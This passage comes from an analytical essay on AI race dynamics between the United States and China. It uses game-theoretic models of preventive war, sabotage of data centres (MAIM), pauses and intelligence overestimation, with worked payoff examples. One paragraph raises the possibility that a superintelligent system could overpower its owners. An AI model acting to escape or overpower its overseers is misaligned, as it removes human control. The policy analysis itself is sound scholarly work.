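| 10% | below 0 | 100 | 500 |

B can buy A off only if A's chance stays above about 56%. The margin is narrow because the shift would hurt A in each of the nine remaining years, while B has only one year's yield with which to compensate it.

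Robert Powell showed in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) that the speed of a state's decline matters as much as its size. If A's chance of winning fell by four percentage points a year, B could compensate A each time, paying 96 in the first year and smaller sums later. A's chance would fall to 24% by the tenth year without a war. But if it fell by five points at once in the first year, B could not offer enough to compensate A. A slow decline leaves time for many small payments, so forecasts of a sudden breakthrough are more dangerous than forecasts of steady progress to the same point.

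Fearon observed that the declining state, A, attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept after B's breakthrough, not because it expects B to attack. B would not need to fight by then, since A would give way. A still fears being at B's mercy, so its attack counts as defensive defection. But A is also defending a share of the region that it owes to its present strength, so B could fairly describe the attack as a war to keep an advantage.

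The argument depends heavily on the cost of war. If a war cost A 500 instead of 100, fighting now would be worth only 100 to A. B could offer A that much from the first year's yield, and A would then have no reason to attack, no matter how far its chance of winning was going to fall.

### Attacking on suspicion

In the example, B also loses by the war, because it gets 300 when it could have had 450 by forgoing the breakthrough and keeping the peaceful division. Economic growth may shift power whether or not a government wants it to, but a state chooses whether to start a weapons programme, and it can decide against one that it expects to bring on a war. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argued this in *Known Unknowns* (2014). They showed that when a rival can see the investment, the threat of preventive war deters it and peace holds. War becomes a danger when a state could hope to finish the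 programme unseen.

In a simplified version of their model, B can secretly build a weapon at a cost of 15. The weapon is worth 50 to B, but B loses 50 if attacked. A discovers one programme in five, and attacks whenever it discovers one. If A attacked only then, B would build, because four chances in five of gaining 50 and one in five of losing 50 give an average gain of 30, which is more than the 15 it spends. But if B were sure to build, A ought to attack even when it had found nothing. And if A always attacked, B would be wasting its 15, so it would not build, and A would have no reason to attack. Neither side has a fixed policy that still makes sense once the other knows it, so each has to be unpredictable.

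Suppose A loses 20 units of value by attacking and 100 by living with B's finished weapon. A is then willing to attack once it thinks there is a one-in-five chance that B has a hidden programme. In equilibrium, B builds about 24% of the time, and A attacks half the time when it has found nothing. About 73% of A's attacks hit a country that has built nothing. If A lost only 10 units by attacking, the figure would rise to 86%, because a state that loses less by attacking will do so on weaker suspicion. Debs and Monteiro also found in their own model that the more effective preventive war is, the more likely a state is to launch it against a country that is not arming.

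Better intelligence would prevent these mistakes, even if it missed most programmes. If A could detect more than 35% of them, B would gain nothing by building, and A could safely take an absence of evidence to mean that B was not building.

Debs and Monteiro's main case is the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003. The United States was far stronger than Iraq, expected an easy victory, and thought a nuclear-armed Iraq would be very dangerous, so ambiguous evidence was enough to prompt an attack. International inspectors had been back in Iraq since November 2002 and had found no revived nuclear programme, but this did little to reassure officials who expected Iraq to hide one. American investigators concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

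The case fits the model's prediction about mistaken attacks, but it fits less well with the assumption that the attacker knows what an attack will cost. The occupation cost the United States far more than the Bush administration had expected, and in the model a higher cost would have required much stronger evidence to justify an attack. People still dispute whether fear was the administration's main motive.

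### Reaching AGI first

Applied to AI, the argument supports two policies. A threatened state can try to get the breakthrough first, or it can try to stop its rival from getting it.

The top recommendation of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, in November 2024 was that Congress fund a programme to race to AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, the wartime effort to build the atomic bomb. The commission also called for multi-year government contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority rating for AI equipment in defence procurement.

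Washington was receptive to this, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, because many people in policy circles had come to believe after the release of ChatGPT that AGI was imminent, that it would arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first would gain lasting dominance. Together, these beliefs describe a large and fast power shift, the kind Powell found most dangerous. To illustrate what the shift might involve, Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND asked the Senate Armed Services Committee to imagine a million programmers, each as capable as the top 1% of human programmers, available at the touch of a button. His list of the security problems that AGI presents begins with "wonder weapons".

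Winning the race leaves the commitment problem in place, because it puts the other country in A's position. If an American programme were about to succeed, China would be the declining state and would have a reason to act while it could. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) describes how exposed such a programme would be. Most AI chips are fabricated and packaged in Taiwan, and moving the supply chains to the United States would take years, so a national project built from existing components would risk installing Chinese "trojan horses" in its own data centres.

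A state could also act first by releasing an AI system before it is ready. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that AGI replaces nuclear deterrence with an incentive to launch an unfinished and unsafe system before the rival does. It calls the present a "suicide region", in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe but fear the other's success more. Launching such a system makes sense only if leaders think defeat would be much worse than a disaster that ruins everyone.

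### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang (2025) think a race for dominance would fail because rivals would not let anyone win it. They argue that a state moving towards sole control of superintelligence threatens every other state's survival, whether it keeps control of the technology or loses it, so the others will sabotage the project before it succeeds. Their options range from espionage and covert cyberattacks to open attacks on power supplies and, at the extreme, missile or bomb strikes on data centres. Since sabotage is easy compared with building the system, a government that understands its position should not try to gain sole control.

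"Superintelligence Strategy" calls this arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, and says it already describes relations between the leading AI powers. The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, in which two nuclear powers hold back from attacking because each could destroy the other in reply. The analogy is loose in one respect, because a state under mutual assured destruction retaliates after an attack, while under MAIM it attacks a country that has so far only been building AI.

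MAIM holds that states will sabotage a bid for dominance and that the prospect of sabotage will deter the bid. Root's game models of the United States and China support only the first claim. In his single-round game, both countries sabotage each other, which means the threat of sabotage has deterred neither. He then added wonder weapons, repeated rounds and the option of a pre-emptive strike, and each addition made the competition more unstable. Conditions for cooperation appeared only when Root included dangers that build up over time and threaten both countries, such as misuse, proliferation and AI systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. The shared cost c has a similar effect in the model by Abraham and colleagues.

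The threat's deterrent effect depends largely on whether states can see what their rivals are doing, as Debs and Monteiro's result would suggest. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, examines this question for artificial superintelligence (ASI). If AI took months or years to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, China would probably have time to notice an American bid for ASI and respond. A large algorithmic discovery could catch China unawares, though such a discovery would be surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

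Even a rival with plenty of time would have to distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary business. A large data centre is easy to see from above, but the same building can be used to train a commercial product or a system meant to overpower other states. In the simplified model, attacks that required few resources were the most likely to hit a country that had built nothing. The ease of sabotage, which Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang count as a strength of the arrangement, would also make mistaken sabotage more common.

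In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race could be more stable. Debs and Monteiro's work supports her view of transparency. However, a faster race leaves less time to compensate a state that is falling behind, so Powell's work counts against her view of speed.

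### Proposals to stop China

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Superpowers and AGI* by Jacob Stokes, a former White House official. The paper recommends that the US government hold an exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and that it prepare to reverse-engineer or steal the technology if China develops it first.

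American models are some months ahead of Chinese ones, so Stokes has in mind a surprise Chinese breakthrough, perhaps one building on the country's strength in robotics. He wants officials to examine diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks and military strikes on data centres, including strikes before the Chinese system is finished. The French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager* reports that he calls strikes the most dangerous option and the one most likely to lead to war. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, said that striking data centres over what China might one day do with them would be reckless.

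Data centres are already military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon's data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. But neither host country has nuclear weapons, and Iran was already at war.

Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for acting early. CNAS holds that AGI would not automatically make its owner dominant. The owner would have to find valuable tasks that AGI could do more cheaply than the alternatives, and might fail to turn AGI into power. AGI might also emerge gradually and out of sight, so a government that planned to act just before its rival succeeded might never know when to act.

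### How likely is a preventive war?

Burdette and Demelash treat preventive war over AGI as a political question. They assume that rapid progress continues, identify the variables that make preventive war more or less likely, and apply them to three scenarios in which pressure to attack might lead to war. On this basis, they judge such a war improbable, and more likely to be fought to keep a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one.

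A state that already has AGI may have more reason to attack than a state trying to prevent a rival's monopoly, even though the state without AGI has more to fear. In the example of A and B, A had no reason to attack when a war meant losses of 500. Now suppose A already has AGI, B will have it in a year, and AGI gives A a 90% chance of winning with losses of only 100. Attacking now is worth 800 to A. If A waits and B catches up, a war will again mean losses of 500 and A will have lost its leverage, so the most it can count on is the first year's 100. A state with a monopoly also knows that the technology works and can use it in the war, whereas a state trying to prevent a monopoly has to fight an equal, possibly over a system that would have worked less well than its makers hoped.

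The closest precedent is the period from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had nuclear weapons. Some Americans urged their government to attack the Soviet Union before it could build its own, but the government did not. After the Soviet test of 1949, President Truman chose to develop the hydrogen bomb, which was a way of acting first without attacking anyone.

The monopolist's reasoning also depends on AGI letting a state win a war with little loss. Fearon, who described the commitment problem thirty years earlier, doubts that it would. He argues in Kreps and colleagues that AGI will not free a state from the danger of nuclear retaliation. To disarm a well-prepared nuclear power in one strike, an attacker would need an enormously complex operation to work the first time, without a rehearsal in real conditions. The defender could use decoys, move its forces at random, disconnect its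 command systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver its weapons. Fearon thinks a perfect missile defence is equally unlikely. Even a country with huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. He worries more about AGI helping individuals and small groups to make weapons of mass destruction. IAPS also cites the difficulty of overcoming nuclear deterrence as one reason to doubt that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage.

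If Fearon is right, both sides have much less reason to act first, because the state that is behind has less to fear from waiting and the state that is ahead can't attack without serious harm to itself. Leaders might still act on a different belief. Miles Brundage warns in the same volume that a state may feel it has to strike first if it thinks a rival is close to neutralising its nuclear deterrent.

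Karl Mueller classifies the ways a state can avert such an attack. It can protect its AI facilities by hardening or hiding them, threaten to retaliate, or offer inducements such as transparency and shared technology. These can work against each other. Hiding facilities makes them harder to hit but also lowers the chance of detection, and in the simplified model a low chance of detection led A to attack a country that had built nothing.

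A threatened state can also limit its potential losses from waiting. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter whatever military capabilities AI gives its adversaries. The strategy does not depend on winning the race or slowing it down. In the payoff tables, it raises S, the outcome for a state that restrains itself while its rival does not, and therefore the tipping belief. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also proposes resilience, together with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to the threats MAIM relies on.

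### How officials behave in simulations

No government has yet had to decide whether to stop a rival's AGI, so the nearest evidence about what officials would do comes from role-play. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* describes a programme that has held hundreds of simulations for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. In RAND's Infinite Potential exercises, participants play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president in a crisis. They learn of a development in advanced AI that is both an immediate emergency and a sign of larger changes to come, and have to recommend a response.

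*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on Two Moonshots, one of its scenarios. A simulated national security adviser led the discussion, and the participants first had to work out what the news meant for the United States. Those who believed that the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive response. All the participants faced the same crisis, so the difference came from what they already believed about the technology. This fits the commitment problem, in which the case for acting depends on how large and lasting the power shift will be. The exercise therefore cannot show whether those who wanted a more aggressive response were right.

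Acting early may also provoke the war it was meant to avoid. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a simulation, set in 2026, with 12 former government officials, academics and AI researchers. Both the American and Chinese teams believed that reaching AGI first would bring them immense power. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China. The moderator ruled that this made a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, where the most advanced chip factories are, more likely. The export block was well short of an attack, but it threatened to leave China permanently behind, and Fearon's declining state decides to fight when it is in that position. However, the higher risk was the moderator's judgement, not a decision by the Chinese team.

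## The view that breaking restraint does not protect the state that breaks it

The argument for acting first depends on the state being safer afterwards. A state that broke an agreement and won the race could still face a war, an AI system it cannot control or a coup at home. If those dangers are bad enough, P in the payoff tables falls towards S, and fear of a rival becomes a weak reason to break restraint. Several writers think this is true of superintelligence. The strongest reply to them is a model in which no state holds back, however great the danger of catastrophe.

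### The Manhattan Trap

People who favour a race to build artificial superintelligence usually believe that the first state to succeed would gain a decisive military advantage. They also assume that governments understand this and care above all about survival. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept both beliefs for the sake of argument and ask what else follows from them.

Breaking restraint could give a state a decisive advantage only if its military power jumped suddenly, since rivals could match gradual progress or interfere before it was complete. Superintelligence would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence.

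A rival about to lose its deterrent would be in the position of Fearon's declining state, so an American project would risk war with China or Russia. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid this and find a problem with each. If China did not realise what superintelligence would mean, it would not be racing, and the United States would not need to race either. If the United States tried to hide its project, it would struggle to conceal the data centres, energy use and supply chains. If China held off attacking because it expected to win, the race would be so close that neither country would have time to spare for safety. The United States would also gain little from its lead if China could steal the American work, but preventing the theft would give China more reason to attack.

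Winning the race would endanger the winner, because a system that could overpower the armed forces of a great power could also overpower its owner. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely this is. They argue that it is more likely if the racing states are right to expect a sudden jump in capability, because such a jump would leave little time to develop methods of control, and competition draws researchers away from that work.

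Even a system that obeyed its owners could destroy the political order they meant to defend. The company, project leader or agency that controlled it would have the same advantage over other Americans that the United States had over other countries. Racing would make this worse because a fast, secret project leaves the public no chance to limit it.

Governments may worry least about the danger at home, since the leaders who decide whether to race might expect to hold the power themselves. The danger of war depends on superintelligence defeating nuclear deterrence, which Fearon doubts. But if Fearon is right, a state could also survive losing the race, which would weaken the main reason for racing. The argument does not apply to a government that expects a large but not decisive advantage, since it can still race for ordinary economic and military gains.

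Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. In their illustration, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing 1. According to their text, a state that races alone gets 2 and one that restrains alone gets 0, though their table appears to swap these two payoffs. A state then does better to hold back if the chance that its rival will do the same is above one in nine. Inspectors could therefore miss a good deal and still give each state enough confidence to hold back. But the payoffs are invented, and states would need more confidence if mutual restraint were worth less compared with mutual racing.

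### When a moratorium serves a state's own interest

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* calculates how bad a catastrophe would have to be before a state chose to pause out of self-interest. In its model, a leader and a laggard each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses takes every precaution and can still win, but a rival that races has better odds. A winner that paused has a safe system, while a winner that raced has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe that ruins both states.

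A safe victory is worth 1. In a winner-takes-all race, a safe defeat is worth 0 and a catastrophe −C, so C is how many times worse a catastrophe is than victory is good. Each country has two thresholds. It pauses alongside a pausing rival if

C ≥ (W / (1 − s)) × (1 − e^(−B)) × L − 1,

and it pauses even while its rival races if

C ≥ (sW / (1 − s)) × (e^B − 1) × L − 1.

L is the country's chance of losing if it and its rival make the same choice. W is the size of the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, and s is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, here 0.85. B, the boost from racing against a rival that pauses, equals (1 − s)/σ, where σ is the uncertainty about the technology. The thresholds below use W = 1 and σ = 0.1.

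| Leader's chance of winning if both choose alike | Leader pauses if laggard pauses | Leader pauses if laggard races | Laggard pauses if leader pauses | Laggard pauses if leader races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no lead) | C ≥ 1.6 | C ≥ 8.9 | C ≥ 1.6 | C ≥ 8.9 |
| 73% | C ≥ 0.4 | C ≥ 4.3 | C ≥ 2.8 | C ≥ 13.4 |
| 88% | always | C ≥ 1.4 | C ≥ 3.6 | C ≥ 16.4 |

When neither country is ahead, both race if C is below 1.6. If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, they are in a stag hunt, in which each does best to pause if the other pauses and to race if the other races. If C is above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

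A lead makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing, because the laggard will probably lose unless it takes risks. If the leader has a 73% chance of winning and C is 5, the leader pauses whatever the laggard does, and the laggard, seeing this, prefers to pause too. If the leader's chance is 88% and C is 2, the leader still pauses but the laggard races. The leader accepts this because it would still win about 62% of the time, and would win safely.

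Greater uncertainty about the technology (σ) favours pausing, because a sprint then improves a country's odds by less. When the countries are level, doubling σ from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the threshold for pausing against a racing rival from 8.9 to 2.2. A smaller prize (W) also favours pausing. With W at 0.7 and σ at 0.1, the same threshold is 5.9.

The 15% risk and the perfect safety of a pause are assumptions, and governments would act on their own estimates of C. Those estimates seem to matter in practice. In the Two Moonshots exercise, Predd and colleagues found that participants who gave more weight to falling behind China than to threats to humanity were inclined to recommend action against China's AI progress.

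### Why a shared catastrophe may not deter

The Lowy Institute commentary on the "suicide region" is a short version of an argument that Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes mathematically. Two countries are already racing to deploy AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy first or let the other do so. Their payoffs are:

First to deploy: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

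Second: SπV − (1 − π)D

V is the value of a safe AGI, π is the chance that the AGI is safe, I is the cost of building it, and D is each country's loss from a catastrophe. S is the share of the value that goes to the country that comes second, which Tan takes to be close to zero. S has a different meaning in the payoff tables.

A country deploys once going first is worth more than going second. The term (1 − π)D appears in both payoffs and cancels, so the condition becomes V > I/((1 − 2S)π), which does not depend on D, the size of the catastrophe.

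For example, suppose I is 10, π is 50% and S is zero. Each country will deploy once V exceeds 20. But if D is 100, deploying has a positive expected value only when V exceeds 120, and if D is 1,000, only when V exceeds 1,020. The suicide region is the range between 20 and the break-even value for a given D, where a country deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. If V and D are both 100, deploying first is worth −10, but letting the rival deploy is worth −50. The region widens as the catastrophe gets worse.

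Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a country that holds back survives. Only the attacker's payoff includes the cost of war, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. With the same numbers and a D of 100, a first strike would have to be worth 120 instead of 20. Tan infers that a limited AI disaster, or "warning shot", would not slow the race by itself, because it would only raise governments' estimates of D.

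One of Tan's remedies is to share the prize. In the example, the second country would need to receive about 45% of the value for both to wait as long as their joint interest requires. But the winner would have to hand over that share after becoming dominant, and the loser has good reason to doubt that it would, because of Fearon's commitment problem.

Tan also argues that verification could set off a final sprint. A country can take its time over safety while inspectors report that its rival is far from finishing. Once they report that the rival is close, a country that is behind may launch whatever it has, safe or not, before it loses the chance. Tan makes this part of the argument only in words, since the equations contain no uncertainty about a rival's progress for inspectors to remove. It also applies better to inspections of a race than of a pause. Under a pause, a rival that is close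 to finishing has already broken the agreement, and its partner would want to know as early as possible.

### Whether one side's restraint changes what the other does

The optimists compare racing with mutual restraint, and Tan compares it with restraint by one side. To make both comparisons, suppose that A is ahead of B and would win any race to superintelligence. A wants only safety, so a safe victory is worth 0 to it. Domination by B is worth −20 and a catastrophe −100. The chance of catastrophe is 44% whoever builds the system.

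Racing is therefore worth −44 to A. If only A holds back, B builds the system, and A faces the same 44% chance of catastrophe plus a 56% chance of domination by B, worth −44 − 11.2 = −55.2 in total. If both hold back, A loses only 5, from paying for inspections and delaying useful technology.

Let p be the chance that B holds back if A does. Restraint is better for A when

−5p − 55.2(1 − p) > −44,

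which means that p must be above 11.2/50.2, or about 22%.

| Cost of catastrophe | Racing | Restraining alone | Mutual restraint | Restraint pays if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −44 | −55.2 | −5 | 22% |
| 200 | −88 | −99.2 | −5 | 12% |
| 1,000 | −440 | −451.2 | −5 | 2.5% |

Racing beats restraining alone by 11.2 in every row because the harm from a catastrophe cancels out, as Tan describes. If B is certain to race, A should race too, however terrible the catastrophe. But the harm does not cancel out when A compares racing with mutual restraint, because under mutual restraint neither country builds the system. As the catastrophe gets worse, A can choose restraint with less confidence that B will do the same.

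Tan treats the rival's acceleration as the default, which in effect sets p, the probability that the rival holds back, at zero. According to Tan, the RAND model, in which a large shared harm can make restraint stable, describes a choice made before the race begins. Katzke and Futerman think p could be high, because each state can see that the other has no reason to build something so dangerous. Inspections would create some initial trust, which would grow as both sides kept the agreement.

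*Are we Doomed to an AI Race* sets no value for p. It works out the best response to a rival that is certain to pause and to one that is certain to race, but in a stag hunt it does not establish which to expect. A simpler model, in the essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, covers the case where p is 1, meaning the rival is certain to pause. A country that builds while its rival pauses creates a danger that would otherwise not exist. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, a 10% chance of doom is enough to make building a mistake. This result shows that an agreement could last once both sides trusted it, but not how they would come to trust it.

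It is reasonable to assume that p is zero in a race that neither side believes the other will stop. The assumption is less reasonable for a state in a working agreement, because the rival's record of compliance is evidence that p is higher. An alarming intelligence report lowers p, but in the example A does better to break restraint only if p falls below 22%. B may also respond to what A does. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds, in a model of firms, that high shared risk rules out perpetual racing when rivals can react to each other over time.

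Even when p is zero, the catastrophe drops out of the comparison between racing and restraint only if A's decision to race doesn't change the catastrophe's probability. If competition made both countries hurry and raised the chance from 44% to 56%, racing would be worth −56, and A would do better to restrain itself alone. If the catastrophe is valued at −1,000, an increase of little more than one percentage point is enough to make restraint the better choice. A bad enough catastrophe can therefore deter A, unless A is confident that its own racing adds almost nothing to the danger.

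The same arithmetic can also favour racing. If A thinks its own system is 39% likely to cause a catastrophe and B's is 44% likely to, the advantage of racing over restraining alone grows from 11.2 to 16.2. If the harm from a catastrophe is set at 1,000, the advantage grows to 61.2. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". Governments that most fear a catastrophe therefore have the strongest reason to race, provided that they trust their own engineers more than their rival's.

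A leader's restraint can also slow a rival that does not want to stop. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) simulates a follower that is six months behind and initially gets 81% of its progress from knowledge that spreads from the leader. When the leader halts, the follower has less and less to learn from it, so catching up takes 12 months instead of six. The chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race, 29% if the leader alone pauses for 12 months while continuing its safety research, and 27% if both pause for that long. The leader thus gets nearly all the benefit of a year's mutual pause without cooperation, but it cannot safely pause for longer alone.

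These are scenario figures, not forecasts, and they rest on the assumption that the first country to finish ends the danger from both programmes. Under that assumption, a 24-month mutual pause lowers the chance of catastrophe to 7%, but the chance is 79% if the follower carries on with its own less careful programme after the leader finishes.

### What a frightened state can do instead

In the example, A would break restraint because restraining alone is worth 11.2 less than racing. A can shrink that gap without racing by making B's success less harmful or by ensuring A can respond in time. It can also look for better evidence about p.

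Stronger defences reduce the harm from domination. If they cut it from 20 to 10, restraining alone is worth −49.6, and A needs only a 13% chance that B will hold back. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr recommends dispersing, hardening and duplicating AI facilities, improving cybersecurity, and preparing society to function through disruption. These measures are meant to guarantee that a country could still retaliate after an attack, as secure nuclear forces did in the Cold War. Mazarr also recommends that the United States keep investing in AI so that it does not fall decisively behind. Continued investment could accompany an agreement between rivals not to attack each other's programmes, but not an agreement to stop developing AI.

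A can also keep its researchers and computers ready to resume. If A could catch B cheating and still win the race half the time, restraining alone would again be worth −49.6. In Gan's main example, the two countries can sustain a pause for 18.9 months if the leader can restart as soon as it detects cheating, but only 10.9 months if restarting takes two months.

Readiness has a drawback, because B can prepare too. In the same simulation, computing power doubles every six months even during a pause, so a follower could catch up in 12 months if it starts cheating when the pause begins, in 8.6 months if it starts a year later, and in 5.7 months if it starts two years later. The threat to resume also has to be credible. When Gan puts the 80% risk of a race into the agreement model, the leader would rather stay paused and be overtaken than restart. The threat becomes credible only after about six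 months of safety research have made a race less dangerous.

Inspection directly affects p. Katzke and Futerman suggest protecting military secrets by keeping the computers that could train a superintelligence apart from those that run military AI, so that inspectors can examine the first without seeing the second. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the pause in Gan's example from 18.9 to 31.8 months. At the start of that pause, a 32% chance of catching a secret advance in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable. But a rival that cheated anyway would succeed 68% of the time, so a state that fears for its survival will probably demand much stricter inspection than it takes to deter a rational cheat.

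## The view that the feared breakthrough is usually exaggerated

Governments rely on intelligence reports, which may be wrong, to judge whether a rival will abandon restraint. Some critics of arms races think these reports usually exaggerate how close the rival is to a breakthrough. *Are you really in a race?*, an essay for people who work on AI risk, argues that the United States twice rushed to build a weapon because able and well-meaning people believed an enemy was about to get it first. In fact, Nazi Germany gave up on an atomic bomb before the American project was properly under way, and the Soviet Union decided against building long-range missiles in large numbers. The essay warns that fear of a Chinese AGI project could lead Americans to repeat the mistake.

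### How estimates become too high

Officials sometimes exaggerate a threat on purpose, but careful and honest analysts can also exaggerate it by planning for the worst case. According to the CIA's *Watching the Bear*, a collection of essays on the agency's analysis of the Soviet Union, analysts sometimes leaned towards the worst plausible threat because an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate seemed to lead only to more military preparation than necessary. They hardly ever considered that Soviet programmes might be partly a response to American ones, and that the extra preparation would then increase the danger.

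Worst-case assumptions also compound. Suppose a rival's secret weapon requires a hidden factory, a working design and a decision to deploy it, and each is 30% likely given the ones before it. The chance of all three is less than 3%, but an analyst who assumes the worst at each step will describe the weapon as if it existed. That description misleads leaders only if they take it for a forecast rather than a worst case.

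Analysts who know little about a rival's plans may assume that it will do what their own government would do in its place, an error known as mirror-imaging. Soviet leaders, for example, assumed that the United States would cheat on the treaty banning biological weapons. Mirror-imaging can also distort estimates of timing. Every other country has taken longer to develop nuclear weapons than the Manhattan Project did, according to the Wilson Center's profile of Alexander H. Montgomery, a political scientist who studies proliferation. An analyst who expects a rival to match the American pace will expect its bomb too soon.

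Analysts can also treat missing evidence as a sign of concealment. Suppose they think there is a 20% chance that a rival has a secret programme, and a 60% chance that their spies would detect it if it existed. If the spies find nothing, the probability should fall to

(0.2 × 0.4) / (0.2 × 0.4 + 0.8) = 9%.

If spies would detect only one secret programme in 20, finding nothing barely lowers the probability that a programme exists, but it gives no reason to raise it. A rival's silence is evidence of a secret only if a rival with nothing to hide would be less likely to stay silent. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb. He was right, and the silence was good evidence because physicists with nothing to hide would have kept publishing.

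Lin (2026) finds that the American military is too optimistic about new technologies because the armed services compete with one another and programme managers misrepresent their projects to win resources. Lin writes about American weapons, but an official who believes that a technology will soon work at home has reason to think it will soon work abroad too. Some people also benefit from alarm, since a rival's progress is a good argument for a larger budget. Lin also notes that people tend to overestimate what a technology will do in the short term and underestimate its long-term effects. A feared breakthrough may therefore be real but further away than it seems.

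Analysts can also advance their careers by confirming what their leaders already believe. Latham, in *Politicization of Intelligence Reporting*, shows why even a president who wants the truth may reward this. Suppose a president is 80% sure that the Soviet Union is arming quickly. Half of intelligence directors are excellent and always right, and the other half are ordinary and right 70% of the time. The president expects an excellent director to report a build-up 80% of the time and an ordinary one to do so 62% of the time. A report of a build-up therefore raises the chance that the director is excellent from 50% to 56%, and a report of no build-up lowers it to 34%. An ordinary director who wants to keep the job has a reason to report a build-up.

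Latham tested this idea by comparing about 300 secret estimates of Soviet bombers and missiles with figures that researchers compiled after the Cold War. More hawkish presidents received higher estimates relative to the true numbers, especially in long-range forecasts. The sample covers only seven presidents, so the result is suggestive at best. The same incentive would lead directors to give dovish presidents estimates that were too low.

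A rival may cause others to overestimate it by boasting. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev said that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages" when they had made only a handful. Boasting is easy and may deter an attack, so a weak state has as much reason to do it as a strong one. A boast is therefore poor evidence of strength, but it may still frighten the other side into building the weapons that the boaster lacks.

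The wording of a question can also bias the answer. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) analyses more than 60,000 judgements by nearly 2,000 national security officials and finds them consistently overconfident. In one test, described by ScienceBlog, half the participants estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more civilians than Boko Haram, and the other half estimated the chance of the reverse. The two averages added up to more than 100%, even though only one of the two possibilities could be true. Officials tended to confirm whichever possibility they were asked about. That tendency is dangerous in a service ordered to look for signs of attack, as Soviet officers were during RYAN.

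### Counting one report several times

A single report can reach a government by several routes and look like several reports. An informant tells one intelligence service, which tells an allied service. A newspaper prints it, and an embassy sends the story home. Before the 2003 war, for example, American claims that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories rested almost entirely on one informant, code-named Curveball, who had invented his account.

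Suppose a government thinks there is a 5% chance, or odds of 1 to 19, that its rival is secretly building a weapon. It then receives a report that is four times as likely if the rival is building the weapon as if it isn't. The report multiplies the odds by four, making them 4 to 19, or a probability of 17%. If the government hears the same report again and mistakes it for a new one, it multiplies the odds by four again.

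| Times the government counts the report | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 19 | 5% |
| 1 | 4 to 19 | 17% |
| 2 | 16 to 19 | 46% |
| 3 | 64 to 19 | 77% |

A state that abandons restraint once it thinks a rival's breakthrough is 50% likely would correctly hold back after counting the report once, but would abandon restraint after counting the same report three times. This error can happen even if nobody lies or is careless with any single document. Three independent reports of the same quality would justify a belief of 77%, so the government has to find out where each one came from, which can be difficult when agencies protect the names of their sources.

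Reports from different people can overlap too. If five visitors to a rival's capital all notice that its physicists are busy, they may all have seen the same small research project.

### The German atomic bomb

In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, written by the physicist Leo Szilard, warning President Roosevelt that nuclear fission might make extremely powerful bombs possible and that German research had begun. *The Principal Uncertainty* (Houghton, 2013) reports that by the summer of 1942 American scientists put the German lead at six months to three years. That June the physicist Arthur Compton wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research office, that he did not see how the United States could catch up unless the Germans had overlooked something or military action delayed them.

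The scientists had good reasons to worry that Germany might be able to build a bomb, but those reasons didn't show that it had decided to build one. German chemists had discovered fission. Germany had captured uranium mines in Czechoslovakia, stocks of ore in Belgium and a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, a material useful in reactors. Werner Heisenberg, whom American physicists considered the natural leader of a German bomb project, had toured the United States in 1939 and turned down every job he was offered.

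Evidence of what Germany was doing was much weaker. On 1 June 1942 Szilard wrote to Compton that a German physicist's son, newly arrived from Switzerland, had told a friend of Szilard's that the Germans had a chain reaction going. The report was at least third-hand, and it was false. Three weeks later Compton sent Bush a pessimistic letter, which may have relied on Szilard's story. Without knowing how much it did, a reader of both letters could not safely have counted them as two separate warnings.

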